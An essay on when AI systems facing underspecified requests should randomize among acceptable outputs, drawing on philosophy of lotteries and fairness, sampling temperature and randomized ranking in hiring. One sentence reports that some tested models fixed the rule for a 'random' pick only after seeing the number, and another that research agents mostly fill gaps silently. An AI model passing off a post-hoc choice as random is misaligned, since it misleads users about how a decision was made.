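# When an AI system should randomize among acceptable outputs rather than choose

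## Requests that leave something open, and the ways to fill it

Requests to generative AI systems rarely specify every detail of the output. A user who types "draw a CEO" hasn't given a sex, age or skin colour, but the picture has to show a particular person. Such a request is underspecified, meaning that several materially different outputs would satisfy it. The system can fill the gap with the same output every time (a fixed default), choose by chance with stated probabilities (a random draw), or ask the user. People have drawn lots for centuries when they had no further reason to prefer one option over another, and philosophers have argued about when doing so is fair. The same question arises, with some new complications, when an AI system answers the same request for a million people.

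Some of these gaps matter more than others. In the CEO example, the person in the output does not exist. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, study the written version, in which a language model invents "a CEO in the United States". They point out that an invented character has no true demographic identity, so no single output is an error. When a user with $100 to give asks for a charity recommendation, whichever organisation the system names stands to gain, and the people served by the other charities may have claims. A claim is a reason of fairness, owed to a particular person, why that person should receive a good. Other requests are plain ties, as when friends who cannot agree between a film and bowling this evening ask the assistant to decide. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, test nearly the same case with a group in Los Angeles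 who are split over the next day's plans and ask a model for a completely random pick.

Systems usually fill such gaps without saying so. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the responses of deep research agents, which search for material and write up an answer, by how they handle an underspecified query: they answer with no sign of having recognised the gap, state an assumption and continue, or ask. The first was the most frequent behaviour for every agent in the study. Some image systems first expand the user's words into a longer description, which can settle the detail before any drawing starts. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) reproduces one expansion in which "a cab driver" became an experienced driver with golden light on "his weathered face", though the user had not said the driver was a man.

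Users partly want the system to guess the details they leave out. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, give the example of a request for a robot relaxing under a tree. The user may have a weak preference about the kind of tree, but stating it takes more effort than it is worth, and a decent guess saves time. But they argue that guesses lean towards majority tastes, so outputs become more alike in the details that users left out.

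### The acceptable set

The acceptable set contains the outputs that satisfy the request and break no other requirement, such as accuracy. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) define this set formally in *Position*. They start with all possible outputs and apply the explicit constraints that the user stated and the implicit ones that the user expects but did not state. Each constraint is a function that gives an output 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The acceptable outputs are those that score 1 on every constraint.

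The only explicit constraint in the charity request is that the answer name a charity. Implicitly, the organisation must also exist, accept donations and spend them on what it advertises. A charity that closed last year is not an acceptable answer, even if it is picked at random. The friends' request is simpler because they supplied the two options themselves. A user who is preparing a slide about the current CEO of a named company has left nothing open about that person's appearance, even if the prompt is short.

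The boundary is hard to find because people leave details out for different reasons, several of which Wagner and colleagues distinguish. A speaker may have a definite result in mind and rely on shared knowledge to convey it, or may have no conscious preference but discover one on seeing the result. A speaker may also be delegating. A manager who tells an engineer to "handle the deployment" trusts the engineer's judgment and would not accept just any decision. The possible results are equally acceptable only in the remaining case, when the speaker is truly indifferent.

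A random draw works well when the user is truly indifferent but badly when the user has delegated the choice. Someone who asks for a charity suggestion has probably delegated, and expects an answer based on reasons. A system that drew a name from the register of charities would misread that request, even if every charity had an equal chance. The friends, by contrast, have asked the system to break a tie. The CEO request could belong almost anywhere on the list, since the same three words can come from a user with a firm picture in mind or from one who needs any figure in a suit. Even when the user is indifferent, other people may object to the pattern across a million such pictures.

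### Choosing, picking and drawing lots

When the acceptable set is known and still has more than one member, "Picking and Choosing", a 1977 paper by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, gives the standard account of how one can be selected. It distinguishes choosing, which is selecting an option because reasons favour it over the others, from picking, which is selecting one when no reason does. In the paper's words, quoted in Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*, a choice among options is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them". Ullmann-Margalit later illustrated picking in *Opting* with a bowl of identical candies: you may take one, and you would rather have one than none, but you have no reason to take any particular candy over another.

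Some philosophers have denied that two options are ever truly tied. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, traces the dispute through the puzzle of Buridan's ass, a hungry animal midway between two equal bales of hay. Leibniz held that some small perception always tips the balance, and Spinoza thought it irrational to regard two options as truly equal. Champagne replies that nothing in physics prevents two soup cans from being equally attractive and equally near, and that shoppers faced with them still pick one.

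Picking need not be trivial, either, since Ullmann-Margalit defines it by the balance of reasons, whatever the stakes. Others think that high stakes change what one ought to do. Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who imagines someone torn between becoming a trapeze artist and becoming a philosopher. Chang thinks that it would be a mistake to just pick a career. The person should instead commit to some consideration, such as a love of sequins, and so make it a reason. Swanepoel and Corks apply this to hiring, where a manager facing two equal candidates might settle on one's membership of a debate club. They argue that present AI systems cannot create reasons in this way.

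Even if Chang is right about careers, the argument doesn't apply well to an assistant that advises strangers. The trapeze artist's commitment counts because she is choosing for her own life. If an assistant broke a tie between two charities by deciding to care about one's founding date, the donor would have no more reason to give to that charity than before, and the other charity would have a grievance. An honest tie-break seems better than an invented reason, so the remaining options are picking and drawing lots.

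In *The Concept of Picking* (2011), the political theorist Peter Stone distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch, giving way to a brute desire, and using a formal lottery such as a coin toss. An agent who picks has run out of reasons and falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. A lottery, as Elster describes it in *Taming Chance* (1987), is an intentional choice to let a non-intentional mechanism decide. Someone who picks a candy makes one selection without knowing what moved their hand, while someone who tosses a coin first decides to toss it, perhaps for good reasons, and then lets the coin determine the outcome.

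Elster points out that somebody has to decide that heads means the film and tails means bowling. Using a second lottery to decide this would require a third to assign the outcomes of the second, so at some stage a person must pick. This does no harm before the toss, but whoever picks after the toss controls the result. Some of the models that Betley and colleagues tested set the rule only after seeing the supposedly random number.

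So a pick can follow a hidden habit. The paper *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that language models trained to follow instructions, when asked for an arbitrary whole number from a range, systematically avoid the first option, the last option and round values. People may do something similar. The paper cites an argument by Kubovy and Psotka that people choosing a number look for an answer that seems spontaneous, which rules out the endpoints and the midpoint.

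Champagne argues that a selection with a hidden cause is not a pick, because explaining it by some feature that caught the eye turns picking into choosing. Stone's account seems better, since a cause need not be a reason. Someone who takes the nearest candy does not suppose that nearness makes it a better candy. For AI outputs, the effect of a habit matters more than whether we call it picking or choosing. A habit gives some options larger chances than others, though nobody has stated or defended those chances. A 50/50 draw sets the chances openly in advance, so people can dispute them.

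A fixed default can look like a random choice to someone who sees only one answer. Swanepoel and Corks describe a system that labels photographs and has reached a tie between "dog" and "cat". An arbitrary rule always picks the label with the lowest index number, while a random rule generates fresh numbers each time and may pick either. Nobody could tell the rules apart from one label, but over a thousand identical ties the arbitrary rule would pick "dog" every time.

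### How a model's probabilities become outputs

At each point in a text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software then selects a token, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Multiplying the probabilities of the selected tokens gives the probability of the whole output, so a model asked to describe a CEO has a probability distribution over all the CEOs it might describe.

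Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens these probabilities before the selection. If the model gives option *i* the probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, then at temperature *T* the software uses

*q<sub>i</sub>* = *p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>1/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>*<sup>1/*T*</sup>

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the likelier options even likelier, and higher ones bring the probabilities closer together. Suppose an open detail depends on a single token, "he" or "she", and the model gives one of them 60% and the other 40%. At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the software squares both numbers, getting 0.36 and 0.16, and divides each by their sum, 0.52, which gives about 69% and 31%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the likelier token approaches 100%.

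| Temperature | Likelier option | Other option | Expected number of the likelier option in a million outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% | 551,000 |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 600,000 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 692,000 |
| Likeliest always taken | 100% | 0% | 1,000,000 |

A modest majority in the model has become the whole of a million answers, though nobody decided that the other 40% should vanish.

A low temperature can also favour the less common kind of person, because it favours the most common wording. If a model opens its description with a name, and gives "John" a probability of 40% and "Mary", "Anna" and "Susan" 20% each, women make up 60% of the characters at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, men make up 57%, and a system that always takes the most likely token, "John", produces only men.

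Many image generators instead start from random noise and refine it into a picture, so this arithmetic applies to them directly only when a language model expands the prompt first. Both kinds of system produce lopsided outputs, for reasons that may have little to do with temperature. When Zheng and colleagues prompted each of six language models 30 times for an American CEO, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) found that most of the image models it tested skewed male for CEOs, and that prompts meant to diversify the results pushed one of them, DALL·E 3, to 100% women. The wording of a request can also change the shares. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) tried five wordings for each occupation and measured how much the percentage of men varied between them. The average standard deviation rose from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in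 the later Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

There is a reasonable argument for always giving the most likely answer. In the model of users that Park and colleagues analyse, guessing the most probable preference for each open detail serves the average user best. If 60% of users want one thing and 40% another, giving everyone the majority's choice satisfies 60% of them. Choosing at random with 60/40 odds satisfies only 52% on average, because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. However, if the system always gives the majority's choice, the same 40% of users never get what they want.

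Ordinary sampling from a model involves chance but is not yet a random draw in the full sense. The chances depend on training data, later tuning, the wording of the prompt and a temperature setting, and usually nobody has stated what they are for the detail in question. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* describes two better methods for when a selection should be random. If the model's probabilities can be inspected, one can discard the invalid options, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and sample from those. If they can't, an outside random number generator can make the selection and pass the result to the model. Both methods give known chances, though these may still be the wrong ones to use.

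Is a draw fair when the system could have looked harder for a reason or asked the user? If so, what probabilities should it use? *Lotteries and Probability Theory* (Stone, 2010) starts from the intuitive answer that a fair lottery gives every possible outcome the same chance. But "every outcome" might mean every charity or every cause that charities serve. For the CEO, it might mean giving each sex an equal chance or a chance in proportion to its share of some real population.

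It can be hard to tell whether a draw was fair. Elster imagines twenty pupils and a good that only ten can have. Someone allocates it by matching the class list with a random-looking string of ten ones and ten zeros. If that person chose the string from among others equally irregular, the pupils may well suspect favouritism, but they could accept even a perfectly regular string once they were satisfied that an unbiased device had produced it. The pupils can at least ask to see the device, whereas a user who receives one picture of one CEO has only the picture to judge by.

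## Why a lottery can be fair

Suppose that two patients each need a kidney and a hospital has only one. Their need, their prospects and everything else that bears on the decision are equal. Many people would toss a coin and call the result fair. It is harder to say why, since one patient gets a kidney and the other gets nothing, exactly as if the doctor had handed it to a favourite. The philosopher John Broome offered an influential explanation in a 1990 paper called "Fairness". Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, reconstructs the argument largely from Broome's own words. It has five steps:

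1. Some of the reasons for giving a person a good are claims, owed to that person.
2. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.
3. Some goods are indivisible, so people with equal claims to one cannot each have a share.
4. A chance of the good can act as a surrogate for it.
5. So equal claims call for equal chances, and unequal claims call for a weighted lottery, in which stronger claims get larger chances.

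### Claims and proportion

If one of the patients is a surgeon who will go on to save other people, that is a reason to give her the kidney, but not a duty owed to her. Her own need may well create such a duty, which Broome calls a claim. He thinks claims can come from needs, rights, debts of gratitude and other sources, and does not try to list them all. Not every need creates a claim. In Piller's example, someone who needs an onion for dinner has a claim on very few people, perhaps only a neighbour they once helped.

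Broome's theory also leaves open what people have a claim to. If they have a claim to a reasonably long life, a patient of 25 has a stronger claim to the kidney than a patient of 70. If they only have a claim to treatment, their ages make no difference. Whoever sets the odds has to settle this first.

Under the second premise, whether the hospital treats one patient fairly depends on how it treats the other. Patients with equal claims should get equal amounts, so a hospital that threw the kidney away would be perfectly fair, because both patients would get nothing. Broome accepts this but does not think the hospital should do it, because people also ought to satisfy claims, and saving a life can matter more than perfect fairness. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) reasons similarly about choosing between saving five people and saving one. Tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but you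 should save the five without tossing, because the greater good overrides fairness.

Some critics think the waste is itself unfair. Vong (2015), in *Fairness, Benefiting by Lottery and the Chancy Satisfaction of Moral Claims*, assumes that fairness is absolute as well as comparative, so giving everyone no chance of a good is less fair than guaranteeing it to everyone. Piller defends the purely comparative view with the case of a teacher who marks every essay by rolling dice. Piller says the teacher treats the students unjustly but not unfairly, since they all have the same claim to proper marking and are all treated alike. Piller recalls a similar remark attributed to Sidney Morgenbesser, who co-wrote "Picking and Choosing". Because the police beat everyone at a protest in 1968, Morgenbesser supposedly said that his own beating was unjust but not unfair.

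People can use "fair" either way, but equal treatment does not excuse the teacher, or an assistant that picks a charity at random from the whole register.

The third premise is obvious for kidneys but less so for smaller goods. Friends who disagree about whether to see a film or go bowling can do one tonight and the other next week, dividing the good over time. They could also stay at home. Piller describes children who cannot agree on a Sunday outing and would rather have no outing than watch a sibling win a draw. On Broome's theory they have a reason for this preference, because staying at home treats them equally and the result of a draw would not. With so little at stake, the benefit of going out may not outweigh that unfairness.

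### What a chance is worth

Broome wrote that a lottery gives each person "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". Many readers took him to mean that a chance of a kidney is a lesser substitute for a kidney. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had defended a similar view in 1988. On their account, a lottery divides a good by dividing the chances of receiving it. If there are *G* units and *P* people with equal claims, each person gets a *G*/*P* chance of one unit, so each patient here gets a chance of 1/2.

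Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, argues that such a chance is not a benefit in its own right. He imagines several hungry people and one can of food. The organisers could give everyone a can opener and then allocate the can, or allocate the can and a single opener together. Under the first procedure, everybody wants an opener, but nobody has a reason to prefer that procedure to the second. It would be a mean joke to tell those who go hungry that at least they got an opener. In the same way, a larger chance in a lottery is better than a smaller one, but it does not follow that a lottery gives people something that other procedures don't.

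Henning also imagines a rescuer who can save either you or one other person. The rescuer will either hold a fair lottery or save whoever's name they wrote down earlier. If you have no idea whose name it is, your probability of survival is 50% either way, and you have no reason to pay for the lottery. Now suppose you are 51% confident that the name is yours. If the chance in a lottery had some value of its own, it could be rational to prefer the lottery anyway, giving up some probability of survival for the sake of a chance of survival, which Henning calls double counting.

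Stone has a related objection, which a review of his book *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews endorses. If having a chance at the kidney compensated people for not getting it, the losers should have had larger chances than the winner, which no lottery could arrange.

Piller replies that these arguments work against Kornhauser and Sager but not against Broome. On Piller's reading of Broome, a lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness rather than anyone's claim. The hospital can treat the patients equally or unequally both in their chances of getting the kidney and in who gets it. Handing the kidney to a favourite treats them unequally in both respects. Tossing a coin gives them equal chances but an unequal result, and throwing the kidney away treats them equally in both respects. This ranking from least to most equal holds even if a losing chance is worth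 nothing to the loser.

Piller's reading makes Broome's theory more plausible, but it leaves open why equal chances matter when some other kinds of equal treatment don't. A hospital that gave both patients identical gowns would also treat them equally in one respect, but the gowns wouldn't make favouritism any fairer. The natural answer is that a lottery gives each patient a chance of getting what they have a claim to. Broome says that a lottery helps only if a chance "counts as a surrogate satisfaction of her claim". So the theory still depends on a weaker form of the fourth premise. A chance need not compensate the loser, but it has to be relevant to the loser's claim, and Broome offers little further argument to someone who doesn't already think it is.

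### Unequal claims

Suppose one patient's claim is stronger than the other's, by 60 to 40. A weighted lottery gives them chances of 60% and 40%. Broome insists that "weaker claims must not simply be overridden by stronger ones", and supports this with an example about food. If two people need the food equally, each should have a 50% chance of getting it. If one turns out to need it very slightly less, it is hard to believe that his fair chance falls from 50% to nothing.

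The philosopher Brad Hooker finds weighted lotteries highly implausible when one person's need is much greater than another's. Suppose one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. If a life is about a thousand times more important, a weighted lottery would give the second person about one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine. Hooker thinks that giving it to the dying person is completely fair, and that nobody should take even this small risk of letting them die.

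Piller thinks Broome can agree. In Piller's example, two colleagues finish a shared task early and one of them may go home. If their contributions were almost equal, a draw at 51% to 49% seems fair. If one did nine times as much work, the other might still win a draw at 90% to 10%, which would be seriously unfair. Each method therefore sacrifices some fairness. Giving the good to the stronger claimant takes away the weaker claimant's chance, while a lottery might give the good to the weaker claimant. Piller judges that the first loss is larger in close cases and the second in lopsided ones, though Broome's theory does not include a way to compare them.

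A little arithmetic shows what this judgment requires. Let the weaker claim have a share *p* of the total strength, so that the stronger has 1 − *p*. Giving the good directly to the stronger claimant removes a chance of *p*. A weighted lottery has a probability *p* of picking the weaker claimant, and the difference in strength, 1 − 2*p*, can measure how unfair that result would be. If *w* is the importance of unfair results relative to lost chances, the lottery is fairer when

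*w* × *p* × (1 − 2*p*) < *p*, or *w* × (1 − 2*p*) < 1

If *w* is 1, the lottery is always fairer, even in the case of the life and the finger. If *w* is 2, the left side is 0.04 at 51/49 and 1.6 at 90/10, so the lottery is fairer in the close case but not in the lopsided one. It stops being fairer at 75/25. On this simple measure, Piller's verdict holds only if results count for more than chances.

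Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues that any fairness in the chances is "lexically posterior" to fairness in outcome, meaning that it counts only when the outcomes are equally fair. In the formula, this makes *w* infinite. The stronger claim then wins without a draw even at 51/49, and lotteries are used only for exact ties. Broome had argued against this restriction. If the slightest difference between claims rules out a lottery, that difference must outweigh the fairness a lottery brings, and fairness is not so easily outweighed. Piller likes the argument but concedes that it begs the question against anyone who sees no fairness in a lottery between unequal claims.

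Nobody can measure a patient's claim to within a percentage point. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood argue in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths of Claims* (2014) that the right weights are almost impossible to calculate, and that Broome rules out methods that might help, such as relying on authorities or rules. They take Broome to require weighted lotteries for unequal claims in general. Sharadin reads him the same way in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016). Piller answers that Broome only warns that experts may be biased, and that the weights are sometimes easy to find, as when one colleague has worked nine hours and another has worked one hour.

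When the strengths of the claims are vague, as with a lost arm against a lost finger, Piller suggests that the allocator could draw a weight at random from a range and then hold the lottery with that weight. For the arm, Piller's range runs from about 75% to 98%. But if every number in the range is equally likely, the arm's overall chance is 86.5%, the same as in a single lottery with that weight, so the allocator has still used a precise weight.

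The objection is much weaker against equal lotteries. If the doctors cannot tell which of two claims is stronger, they can tell both patients so and toss a coin, but they could not defend odds of 63 to 37 that way.

### What the loser still has

Vong thinks that Broome's theory goes wrong when circumstances change after a draw. Suppose a storm washes two sailors, A and B, overboard, and the ship has only one buoy. The captain holds a draw and B wins, but before anyone throws the buoy, C and D fall in too. On Vong's interpretation, Broome would leave A out of the next draw, because A's chance in the first draw already counts as surrogate satisfaction of A's claim. B, C and D would then draw with equal odds. Before the first draw, A and B each had a 1/6 chance of getting the buoy (1/2 × 1/3), while C and D each get a 1/3 chance only because they fell in later.

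On Vong's alternative, the "dual structure" view, each sailor has a procedural claim to a fair chance, which a fair draw satisfies, and a benefit claim to rescue, which only rescue satisfies. A lost the first draw but still has a benefit claim, so Vong would ignore that result and hold a new draw among all four. Broome objected that this ignores B's win. Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, agrees and develops a fix Broome had suggested, in which A stays out of the second draw, B gets a 50% chance, and C and D get 25% each.

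| Sailor | A excluded, equal odds for the rest | All four draw again with equal odds | A excluded, B's odds doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| D | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The fractions are overall chances across both draws. Vong's method and Le Blevennec's give the same overall chances, so those chances are no reason to prefer either method. The methods differ on whether B's earlier win entitles B to anything.

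Piller thinks Vong is among the philosophers who have misdescribed Broome. If a lottery partly satisfies fairness but doesn't satisfy anyone's claim, Broome doesn't need to say that A's claim has gone. Vong's distinction is still useful. The patient who lost the coin toss still needs a kidney, and if a second one arrives the next day, the hospital can't refuse her on the ground that she has already had her chance. Lazenby nevertheless thinks past chances matter somewhat, so if one person has had a chance and another hasn't, that is a reason to give the next chance to the second person, other things being equal.

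### Keeping bad reasons out

Stone defends lotteries because they keep bad reasons out of decisions, an argument that doesn't rely on surrogates. A doctor choosing between the patients might favour one because of race or friendship, perhaps without noticing, and a coin toss prevents this. Stone calls this the sanitizing effect. A lottery also excludes good reasons, so Stone recommends one only when, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones. Stone (2010) argues in *Three Arguments for Lotteries* that three common arguments all depend on this effect. They recommend lotteries because reasons have run out, because lotteries are fair, or because of how they change people's incentives.

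Stone also has a theory of just allocation. It requires an allocator to treat like cases alike, satisfy stronger claims before weaker ones, and waste nothing. It permits a lottery only among the strongest claimants, and it makes throwing the kidney away unjust as well as foolish. The reviewer thinks the ban on waste conflates efficiency with justice, and agrees with Broome that even a justified lottery leaves some unfairness.

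If the purpose is to exclude bad reasons, the chances need not be equal. Spiekermann (*Good reasons for losers*, 2022) points out that even a coin known to be biased can sanitize a decision, provided nobody knows which side it favours before assigning the outcomes. Henning goes further and would let a rescuer draw a date at random and save whoever has the next birthday. If A's birthday falls a week before B's, A has far better odds, but no prejudice has entered the decision. The rescuer could also save whoever blinks next, or simply pick. Henning would not mind if psychologists later found that a rescuer picks the person in the brighter shirt 99 times out of 100, because a liking for bright shirts does not express contempt for anyone.

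Henning accepts that racial and sexual biases are a different matter, but doubts that a lottery is the right protection against them. A sexist doctor will probably go wrong before any lottery is held, by failing to see that the woman's claim is equal to the man's. Anyone who distrusts the doctor to pick between the patients should also distrust the doctor to judge whether their claims are equal.

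This reasoning is more persuasive for a single lifeboat than for a system that answers a million requests. If a model rarely picks the last option in a list, the charity listed last will lose nearly every time. Henning agrees that institutions are responsible for how their decisions are distributed over time, but would use a pattern or a quota instead of a lottery. An institution that faces repeated ties between a woman and a man could alternate, saving a woman first and then a man. Tossing a coin once to decide who goes first would give everybody an equal chance, but Henning thinks it would not make the institution any more impartial.

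An AI system could alternate between two tied charities in the same way, but it would need a record of its answers to other users, and someone would have to keep the list of tied charities. Independent draws need no such record. They also prevent anyone from timing a request to get a particular answer, though they can produce runs of the same answer, which alternating would avoid.

### Consent and a reason for the loser

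A draw can also get its authority from agreement. Henning gives the example of two people with equal claims to use a car who agree to toss a coin for it. After the toss, the loser no longer has an equal claim, and protesting would violate the agreement. Henning thinks this argument cannot be extended to people nobody can ask, such as castaways, by saying that they ought to consent. If they ought to consent because a lottery is fair, its fairness needs a separate defence. If they ought to consent because the rescuer might otherwise give them worse odds, they would be consenting under duress.

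Actual consent avoids both problems. The friends who asked an assistant to decide between a film and bowling have agreed to the draw, and their agreement seems a better justification than any theory of surrogates. But it does not bind anyone else. When a donor agrees to a random charity recommendation, for example, the people whom the other charities serve have not agreed to it.

For Spiekermann, a good lottery has fair probabilities and also lets the allocator truthfully tell the loser, "you could easily have won". This is true after a coin toss, because a tiny change in the throw would have reversed the result. Spiekermann contrasts this with a case in which two fifty-year-olds compete for a good, and the allocator gives it to the one who drew the lower number in a lottery for university places decades earlier. The old lottery was random and nobody remembers the numbers, so the chances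 look equal. But with a lower number, the loser would have studied in another city, made other friends and become a rather different person, so telling them that they could easily have won sounds hollow.

On this view, a draw should happen late, close to the decision. Elster thought the timing was irrelevant, since one random event anywhere in the chain makes the outcome random. The philosopher Johann Frick sees no reason to prefer a ticket for an undetermined lottery to a scratch card whose result is already fixed, if the odds look the same to the buyer. Spiekermann answers that the buyer could easily have taken another card.

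Spiekermann's argument works better for ranking lotteries than for showing that a lottery is necessary. If a prize went to whoever blinked first, someone who blinked a moment too late could easily have won, just like the loser of a lottery. Ruling out that method requires the demand for fair probabilities, which Spiekermann takes from the older theories.

### When nobody has a claim

Broome's argument applies only where someone has a claim. Someone choosing between two identical soup cans has no duty to either can, so fairness neither favours nor forbids a draw. The same holds for an underspecified request whose possible answers affect nobody with a claim. For example, on Broome's theory a lottery cannot be fair to an invented CEO. Lazenby's and Vong's accounts also depend on claims, and Spiekermann's applies only if there is a loser who could ask for a reason. Henning would let the system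 pick. Users could still agree on a draw, but their agreement would then be the reason for holding it.

Stone's argument can apply even here, because a choice can be made for a bad reason without depriving anyone of something they had a claim to. Suppose a user asks for a hotel and two are equally suitable. Even if neither hotel has a claim to be recommended, a payment from one of them to the company that runs the assistant is a bad reason to recommend it. Picking at random keeps the payment out of the decision and removes the incentive to offer it. In the CEO request, the bad influence might be a stereotype that the model learned in training.

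A draw keeps a stereotype out of the decision only if its odds do not come from that stereotype, so sampling from the model's own probabilities may not be enough. When there is no risk that a bad reason will influence the decision, as with the soup cans, Stone's argument gives no reason to prefer a draw to a pick.

The accounts based on claims share two conditions, which Spiekermann lists: the good is impractical to divide, and there are more claims than units. Stone's argument about bad reasons doesn't need the second condition. The accounts otherwise differ in the conditions under which they support a lottery.

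| Account | Further conditions for a lottery | Suitable odds |
|---|---|---|
| Broome, as Piller reads him | Claims are equal or nearly equal, and the benefit of distributing the good outweighs the unfairness of an unequal result | Equal, or in proportion to the claims |
| Lazenby | No available result is fairer than the others | Equal |
| Vong | Several people have benefit claims of similar strength, including people who lost an earlier draw | Equal overall chances for equal claims |
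| Fair procedure, as Henning tests it | Picking, a rotation or a quota would not keep partiality out equally well | Any odds that leave no room for partiality |
| Consent | The people who may lose have actually agreed | Whatever they agreed |
| Spiekermann | Each possible loser could easily have won, as the person they now are | Fair chances, from a late draw |
| Stone | The bad reasons that the draw excludes outweigh the good ones | Equal for equally strong claims; without claims, odds free of the bad reasons |

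## Outputs that give a scarce good to real people

Some open requests have answers that help or hurt real people, unlike a request for a picture of an invented CEO. When a recruiter asks an AI system for the three best applicants out of forty, the people it names get interviews that others could have used. When a visitor asks where to eat, the restaurant it names gets a customer that another could have used. These cases resemble the one with two patients and one kidney, but the applicants are rarely exactly equal, the system can only estimate their merits, and it may rank the same people for many employers.

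### A lottery weighted by claims

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply Broome's argument to such systems. The usual practice is top-*k* selection, in which a model scores every candidate and the *k* highest scores get the *k* places. Against this, they take two conditions for a fair allocation from Broome:

1. People with stronger claims should have a greater chance of getting the good.
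2. Stronger claims should not completely override weaker ones, so everybody with a claim should have some chance.

Top-*k* selection fails the second condition because nobody below the cut-off has any chance. It also fails the first, since the applicant who just missed and the applicant at the bottom both have zero chance, though their claims differ. An equal-chance lottery gives everyone a chance but ignores how strong their claims are.

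The lottery that they propose meets both conditions. It fills the places one at a time, and in each round a candidate with claim *c<sub>i</sub>* has the chance

*w<sub>i</sub>* = *c<sub>i</sub>* / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *c<sub>j</sub>*

where the sum covers everyone not yet selected. Suppose three applicants with claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 compete for two interviews. Their chances of the first interview are 45%, 30% and 25%. Over both rounds, their chances of getting an interview come to 79%, 65% and 56%. Top-*k* selection would have given them 100%, 100% and 0%, and an equal lottery 67% each.

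Jain and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on Broome. A system has to predict people's claims because it never observes them, and those predictions are less certain than a ranked list suggests. In a census dataset used to test income prediction, 95% of people have recorded features that fit examples of both high and low earners. Two models with the same overall accuracy can disagree about the same person, and adding or removing one other person from the training data can change someone's score completely. A firm cut-off treats these scores as if they were certain. Someone with a strong claim may miss out because the few similar people in the data happened to have weak ones, which Jain and colleagues compare to stereotyping.

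The proportional weights are harder to defend than the two conditions. They require a scale on which zero means no claim and twice the score means twice the claim, and few real scores work like that. If two restaurants have 4.8 and 3.2 stars, weighting by stars gives them odds of 60 to 40. Counting only the stars above three gives the same restaurants weights of 1.8 and 0.2, or odds of 90 to 10.

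### Drawing by the chance of deserving the place

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, propose a lottery that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. If the evidence gives a candidate a probability *ρ* of belonging among the best *k*, a ranking should put that candidate in the top *k* with a probability of at least *φρ*, where *φ* runs from 0 (no requirement) to 1 (fully fair). Thompson sampling meets the full standard, *φ* = 1. The system draws a level of merit for each candidate from the probability distribution that the evidence supports, then ranks the candidates by the drawn values. Only the order of those values affects the ranking.

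The two proposals can give very different odds. Suppose two applicants score 80 and 60, and each score has a normally distributed error with a typical size (standard deviation) of 10 points. The first applicant then has a 92% chance of being the better one, and the same chance of winning the place under Thompson sampling. Both chances fall to 61% if the typical error is 50 points and rise to 100% if there is no error, because Singh and colleagues randomize only when it is uncertain who is better. If the scores are treated as the strengths of the applicants' claims, the claim-weighted lottery gives the first applicant a 57% chance in every case, because for Jain and colleagues the weaker applicant still has a claim when the scores are exact.

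Singh and colleagues use a job portal to illustrate an awkward consequence of their rule. One applicant, from a familiar group, is known to have a merit of 1. An unfamiliar group contains one applicant who is very slightly better, while the others in it have a merit of 0, and the portal can't distinguish between them. If the unfamiliar group has ten members, the fully fair portal recommends each of them 10% of the time and never recommends the applicant known to be good. The expected merit of its recommendation drops from 1 to about 0.1. Singh and colleagues see an advantage here, since the rule creates a strong incentive to learn more about the unfamiliar group. But until that happens, the employer usually gets a bad recommendation, and the applicant known to be good gets nothing. The rule is more attractive when the candidates' expected merits are close or *φ* is well below 1.

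### Being shut out everywhere

Losing one competition matters less to a person who can win the next, so Jain and colleagues also look at the systemic exclusion rate, the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects. Suppose ten equally good candidates apply to five companies, each with one place. If all five companies use the same fixed ranking, one candidate gets every offer and 90% get none. If each company holds its own equal lottery, a candidate has a 90% chance of losing any one lottery and about a 59% chance (0.9<sup>5</sup>) of losing all five.

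| How the five companies select | Candidates with at least one offer | Shut out everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| The same fixed ranking | 1 | 90% |
| One equal lottery, whose winner all five accept | 1 | 90% |
| Five independent equal lotteries | 4.1 on average | 59% |
| Coordination, so that all five take different people | 5 | 50% |

A single shared lottery gives everybody an equal chance but excludes as many people as the fixed ranking, so the improvement requires independent draws. The last row also shows that lotteries can make matters worse. If five companies with different tastes already choose five different people, switching to lotteries would raise the exclusion rate from 50% to 59%. Jain and colleagues therefore claim a reduction only when the existing exclusion rate is high enough or there are enough decision-makers.

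Shared rankings are a realistic worry in hiring. Jain and colleagues cite a report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies get hiring tools from the same supplier, HireVue. They also describe how exclusion builds up over time when winning one place strengthens a person's claim to the next. An early lottery would spread those first advantages more widely.

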